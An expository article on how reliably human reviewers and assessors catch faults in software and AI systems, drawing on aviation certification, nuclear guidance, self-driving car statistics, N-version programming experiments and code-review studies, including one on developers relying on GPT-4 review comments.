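# How reliably humans can audit AI and software, with evidence from aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars

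## What it means to audit a system

In engineering, an audit is a structured examination of a system, or of its builder's claims about it, by someone who did not build it. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on audits for decades, and lawmakers and AI developers have since adopted the idea. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, though the conditions under which it works are not yet well understood. How much it improves safety depends heavily on the share of the faults present that the human finds.

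### Three jobs under one name

People use "human oversight" for at least three jobs, and evidence about one of them doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

Review means reading a piece of work to find its faults before anyone uses it. The work can be code, a design or the output of an AI. For example, a programmer might check two hundred lines that a colleague wrote for an autopilot before anyone flies with them. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a patient's scan is also reviewing, although Gaube and colleagues classify that example as "real-time oversight", so the vocabulary isn't settled.

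In another kind of audit, an assessor judges an argument that a system is safe. For example, a company that wants to run driverless cars in a city writes a long document arguing that they are acceptably safe there, with test results and analyses attached, and an outside assessor decides whether the conclusion follows. Engineers call such a document a safety case. The seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) defines it as the documented argument that a system is safe, which the developer gives to external assessors. Sometimes the assessor instead judges a process, such as a company's safety management system, which is its set of standing procedures for finding, judging and correcting hazards. An assessor can judge an argument or a process without reading the code.

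Supervision means watching or answering for a system while it operates, with the power to step in, as a driver does when they switch on highway assist and keep watching the road. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) distinguishes driver-support features, which a human must supervise continuously, from automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task and expect no attentive driver. Unlike a reviewer, who can reread a page, a supervisor may have only a second or two to respond. Supervisors also have to cope with automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system does without seeking other evidence. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

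These jobs also catch different faults. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers worried about fire in an aircraft's electronics bay add a fire-suppression system, and must then consider what happens if that system fails. Someone who checks the system's code against its specification could find no errors and never reach that question, because the specification leaves it out. Finding the problem takes hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how the system and its surroundings could combine to cause harm.

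According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the implementation against its safety requirements, even though the methods are quite elementary, mainly code review, testing and static analysis (tools that scan code without running it). They attribute all modern aircraft failures to the requirements themselves, but give no tally to support this. If they are right, this is evidence in favour of code review as aviation practises it, which they describe as slow and expensive. We can't infer much from this about a programmer skimming a colleague's changes.

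### Counting what a reviewer misses

Suppose a program contains 100 faults and a reviewer finds 60 of them. The detection rate is 60%, and the 40 remaining faults are misses. If the reviewer also flags 15 pieces of correct code, those are false alarms. Studies of reviewers have to count false alarms too, because a reviewer who flagged every line would have a detection rate of 100% without helping anyone find the faults.

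Suppose a program has 100 faults and a reviewer finds 60 of them. The developers fix those 60, the reviewer confirms the fixes, and the final report is clean. A second program that had only 60 faults, all found and fixed, would produce a fault list of the same length and the same clean report. A manager with both reports could not tell which program still has 40 faults.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the measured claim, which is what somebody did and observed, from the useful claim that people want to draw from it. For example, a reviewer's measured claim might be "I read the code and found nothing more", while the useful claim is "there is nothing more to find". Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of how good the reading was, and the core of that theory is the reviewer's detection rate.

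How far a clean report can be trusted depends heavily on the reviewer's detection rate. Suppose 100 software modules, half of which contain one serious fault, go to a reviewer who detects 60% of faults and raises no false alarms. The reviewer passes all 50 sound modules and misses the faults in 20 of the others, so 20 of the 70 clean reports, or about 29%, are wrong. The chance that a module had a fault was 50% before the review, so the review was worth doing, but a substantial risk remains. With a 95% detection rate, about 5% of clean reports would be wrong.

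Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many faults a system had, so nobody can directly calculate what share of them a reviewer found. Experimenters estimate this share by planting faults of their own, called seeded faults. If they plant 20 and the reviewer finds 12, they estimate the detection rate at 60%. If the same reviewer also found 60 faults that nobody planted, the best guess is that there were about 100 of those, of which 40 remain. This assumes that planted faults are about as hard to spot as natural ones, which is difficult to check.

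The obvious remedy for what one reviewer misses is a second reviewer, preferably an independent one. But "independent" has two meanings. In an organisation, it means that the builder doesn't control the reviewer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some people in the industry do certification work on its behalf. Its *Organization Designation Authorization Program; establishment* treats them as legally distinct from their employer while they do that work.

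In statistics, independence means that one checker's misses don't make another's more likely. Suppose a system has 100 faults and two reviewers each find 60% of them. If the reviewers are independent, the second finds 60% of the 40 faults the first missed, leaving 16. If they learned from the same textbook and miss the same things, the second may find nothing new, leaving all 40. Most real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between, and the more their misses overlap, the more dependent they are. An organisation chart doesn't show this dependence, because an outside firm can be entirely free of the builder's control and still miss much the same faults if it uses the builder's checklist and people with the same training.

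Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about software that runs alongside a separately developed second version. They have little doubt that the second version makes the whole system more reliable, but they think it is very difficult to establish how much more, because "you cannot simply assume that failures are independent".

### Why a neural network is harder to audit than code

In conventional safety-critical software, an auditor can trace each requirement, such as that the autopilot must hold altitude within some range, to the lines of source code that implement it and the tests that exercise those lines. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* describes such complete traceability as the backbone evidence of a safety case. It lets the auditor check line by line for code that serves no requirement and for requirements that no code implements.

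An auditor can't learn much about how a neural network behaves by reading its code, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights. These are numbers, often hundreds of millions of them or more, that a training algorithm adjusts until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Programmers write the code that multiplies and adds the weights, which a reviewer can read like any other code. But much the same code could run a network that spots pedestrians and one that spots tumours. The two networks would differ mostly in their weights, which no human wrote.

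*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop for crossing pedestrians and uses a neural network to detect them. Should an auditor trace that requirement to specific parts of the network or to the training examples, which might be a million pictures of people crossing the road? *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that developers can typically trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but not to the elements of the network that deal with it. They can therefore show that the network handles particular pedestrians, but not that it handles pedestrians in general.

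Structural coverage, a measure used in testing ordinary code, also loses nearly all its value for neural networks. It is roughly the share of the code that tests have run, and code that no test has reached is a warning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron in a network does some work on every input, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage.

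The hardest part may be that auditors often have no complete specification to check the system against. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) argues that a network's data is part of its specification, because the examples define what the network should do, alongside whatever conventional rules engineers can write down, such as traffic law. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, still raised this problem in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, writing that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully through requirements. This also makes it harder to measure a detection rate, the share of all faults present that auditors find, because two competent auditors can disagree about whether a fault exists when no document settles what the right output would have been.

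These difficulties apply to auditing an AI model, not to auditing what it produces. When a language model writes a program, the program is ordinary code, and a person can review it like any other.

Bloomfield and Rushby think auditors of a model are left mostly with black-box work: random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). They judge that these methods deliver "very low confidence". Regulators have responded by limiting where a network may be used. Aviation grades components by how severe the effects of their failure would be, with A the most severe. Under EASA's guidance of March 2024, the agency will at first accept no machine-learning component at levels A or B. The draft industry standard sets the same limit, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which were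 then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026.

Below that ceiling, approval is possible. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, and it agreed with the FAA on what evidence would count. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe that evidence as an account of the design and intended use, the training data and procedure, and test results. Hardly any of it involves reading the network, so the auditor mainly judges how people made it and how it performed. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report the FAA's concern that the draft standard focuses on the development process at the expense of evaluating the finished product.

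### Who signs off

In the United States the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, as Bloomfield and Rushby note. Manufacturers do much of the checking themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019) explains that the law allows the FAA to rely on approved companies to certify that a design complies with the rules. The FAA still issues the type certificate, which approves the design itself. As of March 2020, the approved companies could not issue an original or amended one, according to the reference page *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)*. In nuclear power, the operator must satisfy a government regulator on safety before it receives a licence. That regulator is the Nuclear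 Regulatory Commission in the United States and the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Britain. American cars, including self-driving ones, normally need no such approval at federal level. NHTSA (2020) explains that the law requires the manufacturer to certify that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and that a company whose vehicle does not meet all of them can apply to NHTSA for an exemption to sell or deploy it. Some states, including California, require their own permits.

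### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can count misses properly only in an experiment, where they know which faults they planted. To do this, they simplify the work. The code is short enough to read in one session, participants usually know they are in a study and may guess that there is something to find, and the faults are limited to those the experimenters thought to plant. Reviewers doing routine work have deadlines and may have just read a long run of clean code, so it isn't obvious whether they would miss more or fewer faults than the participants did.

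Accident investigations, by contrast, examine real systems and auditors who worked under real pressure. Investigators with access to documents and witnesses can often reconstruct who looked at the fault and why they let it pass. But they investigate only after something has gone wrong. Suppose ten accidents each trace back to a different dangerous fault that reviewers missed. The accident records would look the same whether reviewers had caught 10 of 20 dangerous faults (50%) or 990 of 1,000 (99%), because the faults they caught never led to accidents. An industry's own error reports fill some of this gap because they include errors that did no harm, but only those that someone noticed and wrote down.

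Fleet data, such as crashes per million miles, measure real-world outcomes the public cares about, but they are poor evidence of what caused those outcomes. If a fleet of driverless cars crashes less often than human drivers do, the reason could be a thorough audit before launch. It could also be good engineering that no audit improved, control-centre staff who help the cars out of trouble, or the company's choice of wide streets and dry weather. Measuring how much the audit contributed would require a comparable fleet that launched without one, which a regulator would probably not allow.

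## What statistics can show about very rare failures

When failures are fairly common, engineers can measure a system's reliability by running it until its failure rate becomes clear. But the failures that most worry aviation, nuclear and road-safety regulators are so rare that this test would often take longer than anyone could wait, so regulators also rely on people to read the system's code or judge its safety case.

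### How long a system must run without failing

If a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. For example, a system that fails once per 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of getting through a 1,000-hour test without failing. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a system fails less often than that.

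To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a test that a system failing at rate λ would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 and solving for t gives:

t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Ruling out a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 failure-free hours. If the system fails once during the test, the testers need about 4,700 hours instead.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual requirement for airliners as less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the formula, showing that a system meets this requirement would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need roughly 340 years to accumulate them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system that only just met this strict target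 would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

Cars have a much less demanding benchmark than airliners, because human drivers kill people far more often. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their death rate was below the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, had driven itself about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

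That assumes no one dies during the test. If one person died, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles, by the same formula that gave 4,700 hours above. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%, if it were about the same as that of human drivers. The test would have to include about 96 deaths, which would take some 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

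RAND's larger figures, including 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, use the Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this approximation is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 44 fatalities in 5 billion miles, and Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when they expect more than 30. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the approximation.

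We can learn much more from robotaxi crash rates about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are more common. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a lower rate.

All these figures depend on the test resembling real use, somebody noticing every failure and the system staying the same throughout. The last condition is especially hard to meet with software, because when programmers fix a failure they change the system and may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time again.

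### Why better testing methods don't close the gap

In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA examined whether engineers could get around the problem with a cleverer test. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers the main options for demonstrating failure rates below about one in 10 million per hour, which they called "ultrareliability".

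Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. A faulty program has its fault from the start and fails the same way under the same conditions. But its inputs, such as readings from an aircraft's sensors, arrive unpredictably, so its failures occur at times that look random. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance of failure per input, which leads to the formula above. They note that a chance that varied over time would be even harder to estimate.

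Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers test a program and fix each fault that appears. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these failure rates and predicts the rate after the next fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the programmers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the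 last required fix ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates favor testing because they assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

Testing tends to find the most troublesome faults first. A fault that causes a failure every hour appears almost at once, while one that causes a failure every century will probably never appear in a test. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once every 5,000 years of execution. They also followed the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. By the 130th, the ratio had risen to 70, so each further improvement took proportionally longer.

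Testers can also run the test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli considered testing a slow system, which receives one input a minute, at 1,000 times normal speed. The last necessary fault would still take between 19 and 66 years to appear in the six programs. Computers have improved greatly since then, and Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap machines have made extensive simulated testing feasible. But somebody then has to trust both the simulation and the program that decides whether each of the billions of outputs was right.

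These results show that a feasible amount of testing can't distinguish software that meets the target from software that misses it by several orders of magnitude. They don't prove that nobody can build software that reliable. How low a failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much they can test it. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but in 2011 the two denied ever having set one.

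### Judging how people built the system

Butler and Finelli thought this left engineers with two choices, neither "very appealing". They could lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up on showing by experiment that a system meets it.

British nuclear guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini described it in 1993, took the first approach. Under it, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. By the formula above, testers could demonstrate that rate by running about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible. Pressure for larger claims continued, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, had to fail no more than once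 in a billion demands.

Aviation took the second approach. Its 1985 software standard, DO-178A, stated that existing methods of estimating the probability of software errors could not be trusted to the degree certification required. It therefore set no numerical limit on errors and gave guidelines on good practice and documentation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a later passage from an avionics standard that, for much the same reason, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process. So assessors check whether the developers reviewed the code, traced each requirement and tested what they should have.

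*Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics and electrical systems at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence an assessor can place in a method that has succeeded on all of a company's previous projects. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the method and sees n successes in n projects, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system misses its target. That is far too high to support a claimed failure probability of one in a billion.

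Even this is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. It also assumes that all ten earlier systems met their targets, which people usually can't know until the systems have been in use for a very long time. Bloomfield and Rushby describe aviation software's good record, but that record built up only after the aircraft entered service, and it is evidence for the reliability of a new kind of system only as far as the new system resembles the old.

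Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommended good practice, such as simple designs and small changes to proven ones, but denied that it could justify claims of such low failure rates. Some people took their argument to mean that aviation was right to certify software without demonstrating a one-in-a-billion failure rate, since nobody could demonstrate it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected this conclusion. They wanted the industry to collect evidence about which practices work, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" later turns out to be false, and complained that it still wasn't doing so.

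### What an assessor believes before the test

The 275-million-mile calculation uses only the miles the car has driven. In practice, an assessor also knows how the company designed the car, how the car performed in simulation and how similar cars have performed. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can use this knowledge to set a prior, which is the starting probability that the car is safe enough, and then update that probability as the miles accumulate.

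A group including Strigini and Zhao reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way. In a December 2025 post in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one member explained that they asked how far driving strengthens the claims a company could already make. The member called this more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking abundant precautions that support some confidence in it before it goes on the road.

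A simplified example shows how much a prior can help. Suppose an assessor thinks a driverless car either kills people at the human rate or is ten times safer, and gives the safer possibility a 90% chance. A mile without a death is slightly more likely if the car is the safer kind, so each one raises the assessor's confidence that it is. That confidence reaches 95% after about 76 million miles without a death, a little more than a quarter of 275 million.

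But a car that kills people at the human rate would have a 44% chance of driving 76 million miles without a death, so most of the first assessor's final confidence came from what they believed before the test. A second assessor who began 50% confident would reach only 68% after the same miles, and would need about 300 million miles without a death to reach 95%. Assessors who disagree about the development process will therefore still disagree after a test of this length.

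Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing at higher reliabilities. Suppose a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing. In one of their examples, an assessor can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another million hours only if they believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million. An assessor who starts with no such belief can conclude only that it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, under their model of ignorance.

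Bayesian methods are therefore a good answer to the complaint that Kalra and Paddock discard evidence, and they make assessors state how much they are relying on that evidence. The methods can't show whether 90% was a reasonable starting point. That depends on how well people carried out and checked the design work, which is another reason to find out how many faults reviewers miss.

### Whether people working separately make different mistakes

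Perhaps regulators could make up for one reviewer's weaknesses by adding more reviewers. If each reviewer misses 10% of the faults and their misses are independent, a team of three would miss one fault in 1,000, and a team of nine would miss one in a billion.

Engineers had a similar hope for programs. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Hardware engineers already used spare components this way, since two well-separated parts are unlikely to wear out at the same time. If programs also failed independently, three mediocre versions could together form an extremely reliable system.

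In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, which were different for each student so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million new cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been run on several million tests.

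Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on only about 700 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases. Instead, this happened on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot about 180. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. The faults didn't come from one university's teaching either, since the preliminary analysis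 found that each involved students from both universities. The version written by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several of the shared faults.

Voting still helped a lot. According to figures in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, groups of three versions failed on about 40 cases in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. But the individual failure rates imply that, if the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one case in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of about 40.

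The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students. They called the programming process casual and the acceptance tests inadequate, and said that their own study, which had stricter development rules, got different results. Programmers in that study removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

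Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. In their experiment, some of the faults that made programs fail together were in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. They could find no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence, and it had published no failure rates. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's. It ran them on 921,000 cases and also found that the failures were not independent.

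The reply seems convincing on whether one can assume independence, but it doesn't settle how large the dependence will be elsewhere. The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Versions written by a single model are presumably more alike than versions written by students at two universities.

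A larger experiment wouldn't settle the question of independence for aviation either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once per 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and be tempted to declare them independent.

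### Why two checkers miss the same faults

Knight and Leveson studied people who wrote programs, not people who checked them, but both must think through the same problem, and its difficult parts may be difficult for everyone. In their reply, they cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that people who design tests are prone to the same errors as programmers.

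Eckhardt and Lee had put this idea into mathematical form in 1985. Their model concerned programs and inputs, but it works in the same way for checkers and faults. Give each fault a miss rate m, the chance that a randomly chosen checker overlooks it. If two checkers work separately, the chance that both overlook that particular fault is m × m, or m². The chance that both overlook a typical fault is then the mean of m² over all the faults. This is always at least as large as the square of the mean miss rate, which is what someone would calculate by assuming independence. The difference between them is the variance of m, a measure of how much the faults differ in difficulty:

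mean of m² = (mean of m)² + variance of m

Suppose that half of the faults are easy, and a checker misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and a checker misses 95% of them. One checker then misses 50% of all faults on average. Two checkers both miss 0.25% of the easy faults (0.05²) and 90.25% of the hard ones (0.95²), so adding the second checker reduces the share of undetected faults only from 50% to about 45%. If the checkers' misses were independent across all faults, the share would fall to 25%.

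The checkers in this example tend to miss the same faults, even though none of them copied another or skipped any work. For any given fault, one checker's miss doesn't make another's more likely. But a miss means the fault is probably one of the hard ones, which the next checker will probably miss too. Hiring more checkers of the same kind therefore doesn't help much. After ten checkers, about 30% of the faults would remain, compared with 0.1% if their misses were independent.

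These miss rates are deliberately extreme. If every fault were equally hard to find, the variance would be zero and the usual multiplication would be correct. Real faults are somewhere between these two cases, and only data on real checkers can show where. Nuclear risk analysts use formulas that raise the second checker's assumed chance of error when the two checks are closely linked.

The same arithmetic suggests choosing a second checker, whether a person or a tool, that is good at catching the faults the first tends to miss. Suppose the second checker misses 5% of the faults that are hard for the first and 95% of those that are easy for it. Like the first, it misses half of all faults when working alone. But the chance that both miss any given fault is only 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 5%.

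## Experiments and field data on people reading code

How much a second reviewer adds depends on which faults the first one misses and how often. Measuring this requires data on real reviewers, much of which comes from experiments in which researchers give programmers faulty code and count the faults they find.

### Formal inspection

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a strict five-step procedure for reading code in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development*. It takes a team of about four: a moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester.

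1. The designer gives the whole team an overview of what the program is for and how it works.
2. Each member prepares alone by studying the documents, along with a list of the error types that recent inspections found most often.
3. The team meets for no more than two hours. One member talks through the code piece by piece, covering every branch, while the others look for errors. The moderator records each error and how serious it is, and the team doesn't discuss how to fix it.
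4. The programmer or designer fixes the errors.
5. The moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan gave an example from the insurer Aetna, where inspections found 82% of the errors known by the end of a program's first six months in use. This is encouraging, but the true detection rate could be lower, because the program may have had errors that nobody had found yet.

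*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) explains that most organisations now use a lighter process called modern code review. A programmer submits a proposed change, often called a pull request, and one or more colleagues read it when they have time. If they approve it, someone merges it into the shared program. There is no meeting, and nobody has to read every branch aloud. Braz and colleagues report strong evidence that the results are less predictable than those of formal inspection, so Fagan's 82% is a poor guide to a typical review today.

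Basili and Selby ran a more controlled test of code reading in 1987 (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*). They had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in programs of up to a few hundred lines, either by reading the code or by running one of two kinds of test. The readers worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.

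Participants in Basili and Selby's experiment found only about half of the faults on average. The professionals found more by reading than by either kind of testing, but the students found no more by reading than by the better of the two. Participants also estimated what share of the faults they had found, and those who had read the code estimated most accurately. Accurate estimates are useful because nobody can check them outside an experiment.

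### Vulnerabilities that reviewers overlook

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. It can be especially hard to notice because the program may work correctly for everyone who uses it as intended.

Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). Nobody found all seven, and the average developer found between two and three. More experienced developers weren't reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more partly because they were more willing to flag things.

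*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment on why reviewers miss vulnerabilities. It had 146 volunteers, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each volunteer reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers said they were studying code review and didn't mention security. They had planted one of two vulnerabilities in each volunteer's change, chosen at random. Both were failures to check something a user had entered.

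Eighty people got code with a SQL injection vulnerability, which appears in textbooks. The program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type text that altered the command. The other 66 got code that accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. The code on the screen was enough to spot either vulnerability.

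After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who hadn't found it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

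Braz and colleagues write that 18% of developers found the unchecked quantity in the first review, but the counts in their table give 21%. They also write that developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate for the SQL injection was about three times the rate for the unchecked quantity.

Even after the warning, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) had not found their vulnerability. Some may not have looked again, because anyone who believed they had already found it could skip the second review. The code also contained an ordinary bug, planted to check that people were making an effort, and several participants mistook it for the vulnerability.

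Checking the input fixes both vulnerabilities. Participants who found the SQL injection often said they recognised it, and some had dealt with one before. The unchecked quantity does not match such a well-known example, so a reviewer has to imagine what a dishonest user might type. Many people who at first missed a vulnerability said they had been looking for other things, such as good programming style.

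The warning came with a second chance to read the code, so some participants might have found their vulnerability without the warning. Braz and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2022 experiment by comparing separate groups who each reviewed the code once. They gave 150 people a 160-line change that registered users for a web service and contained two planted vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

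Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one (3%) noticed the error log vulnerability and seven (21%) noticed the MD5 vulnerability. Of the other 117, who were asked to focus on security, about 46% found the first and about 62% found the second.

Some of those 117 also had a checklist. One version had 22 questions, and another had only seven, all relevant to the change. Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond that of the instruction to focus on security. Each group had only 35 to 41 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

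Asking reviewers to think about security takes little effort and seems to work well. But reviewers can't concentrate on everything at once, so those who focus on security may miss more faults of other kinds. The experiment couldn't show whether they do, because the researchers had removed other problems from the code.

Reviewers' own accounts of what they look for are unreliable. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 practitioners which issues they focus on in a review, and only nine mentioned security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it.

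Across the two experiments, the share of people who found a given vulnerability on first reading ranged from 3% to 65%, even though all the changes were short. The rate depends heavily on the fault and on what reviewers think they are looking for, so a company can't apply a single detection rate from this research to its own reviewers. The volunteers also had nothing at stake. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may pay closer attention to a project they work on every day, though those developers also have longer changes to read and deadlines to meet.

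### What AI suggestions do to a reviewer

Many teams now have an AI model review each change, and a human reviewer may see its comments before starting to read. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects what people find. In the experiment, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of short programs, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues in total. Developers worked without help in a third of the reviews. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit or add to. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last review but told the developers that it was automatic.

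Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, and their final reviews listed more issues than those of developers working alone (an average of 11.8, compared with 7.7). But they found no more of the planted issues (a median of 50% with or without GPT-4). Two outside developers rated the additional issues that GPT-4 raised as less severe than the planted ones.

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had searched as well as they did alone, and had missed issues independently of GPT-4, the final reviews would have contained about 71%. So the developers added very little to GPT-4's reviews.

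One explanation is that people and GPT-4 found the same easy issues. Another is automation bias, which the data on where people commented support. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review mostly commented on the places it had flagged. Those who worked alone varied much more in where they commented, and together they covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for the GPT-4 group. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

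Developers who received the complete list usually kept everything on it, so they reported nearly all the planted issues. They saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Since every planted issue on the list was real, this part of the experiment didn't test how well they could reject false ones.

Only a minority of the planted issues were bugs. Most were problems that would make the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which changes how much a reviewer can gain from AI help, but not necessarily how the reviewer behaves.

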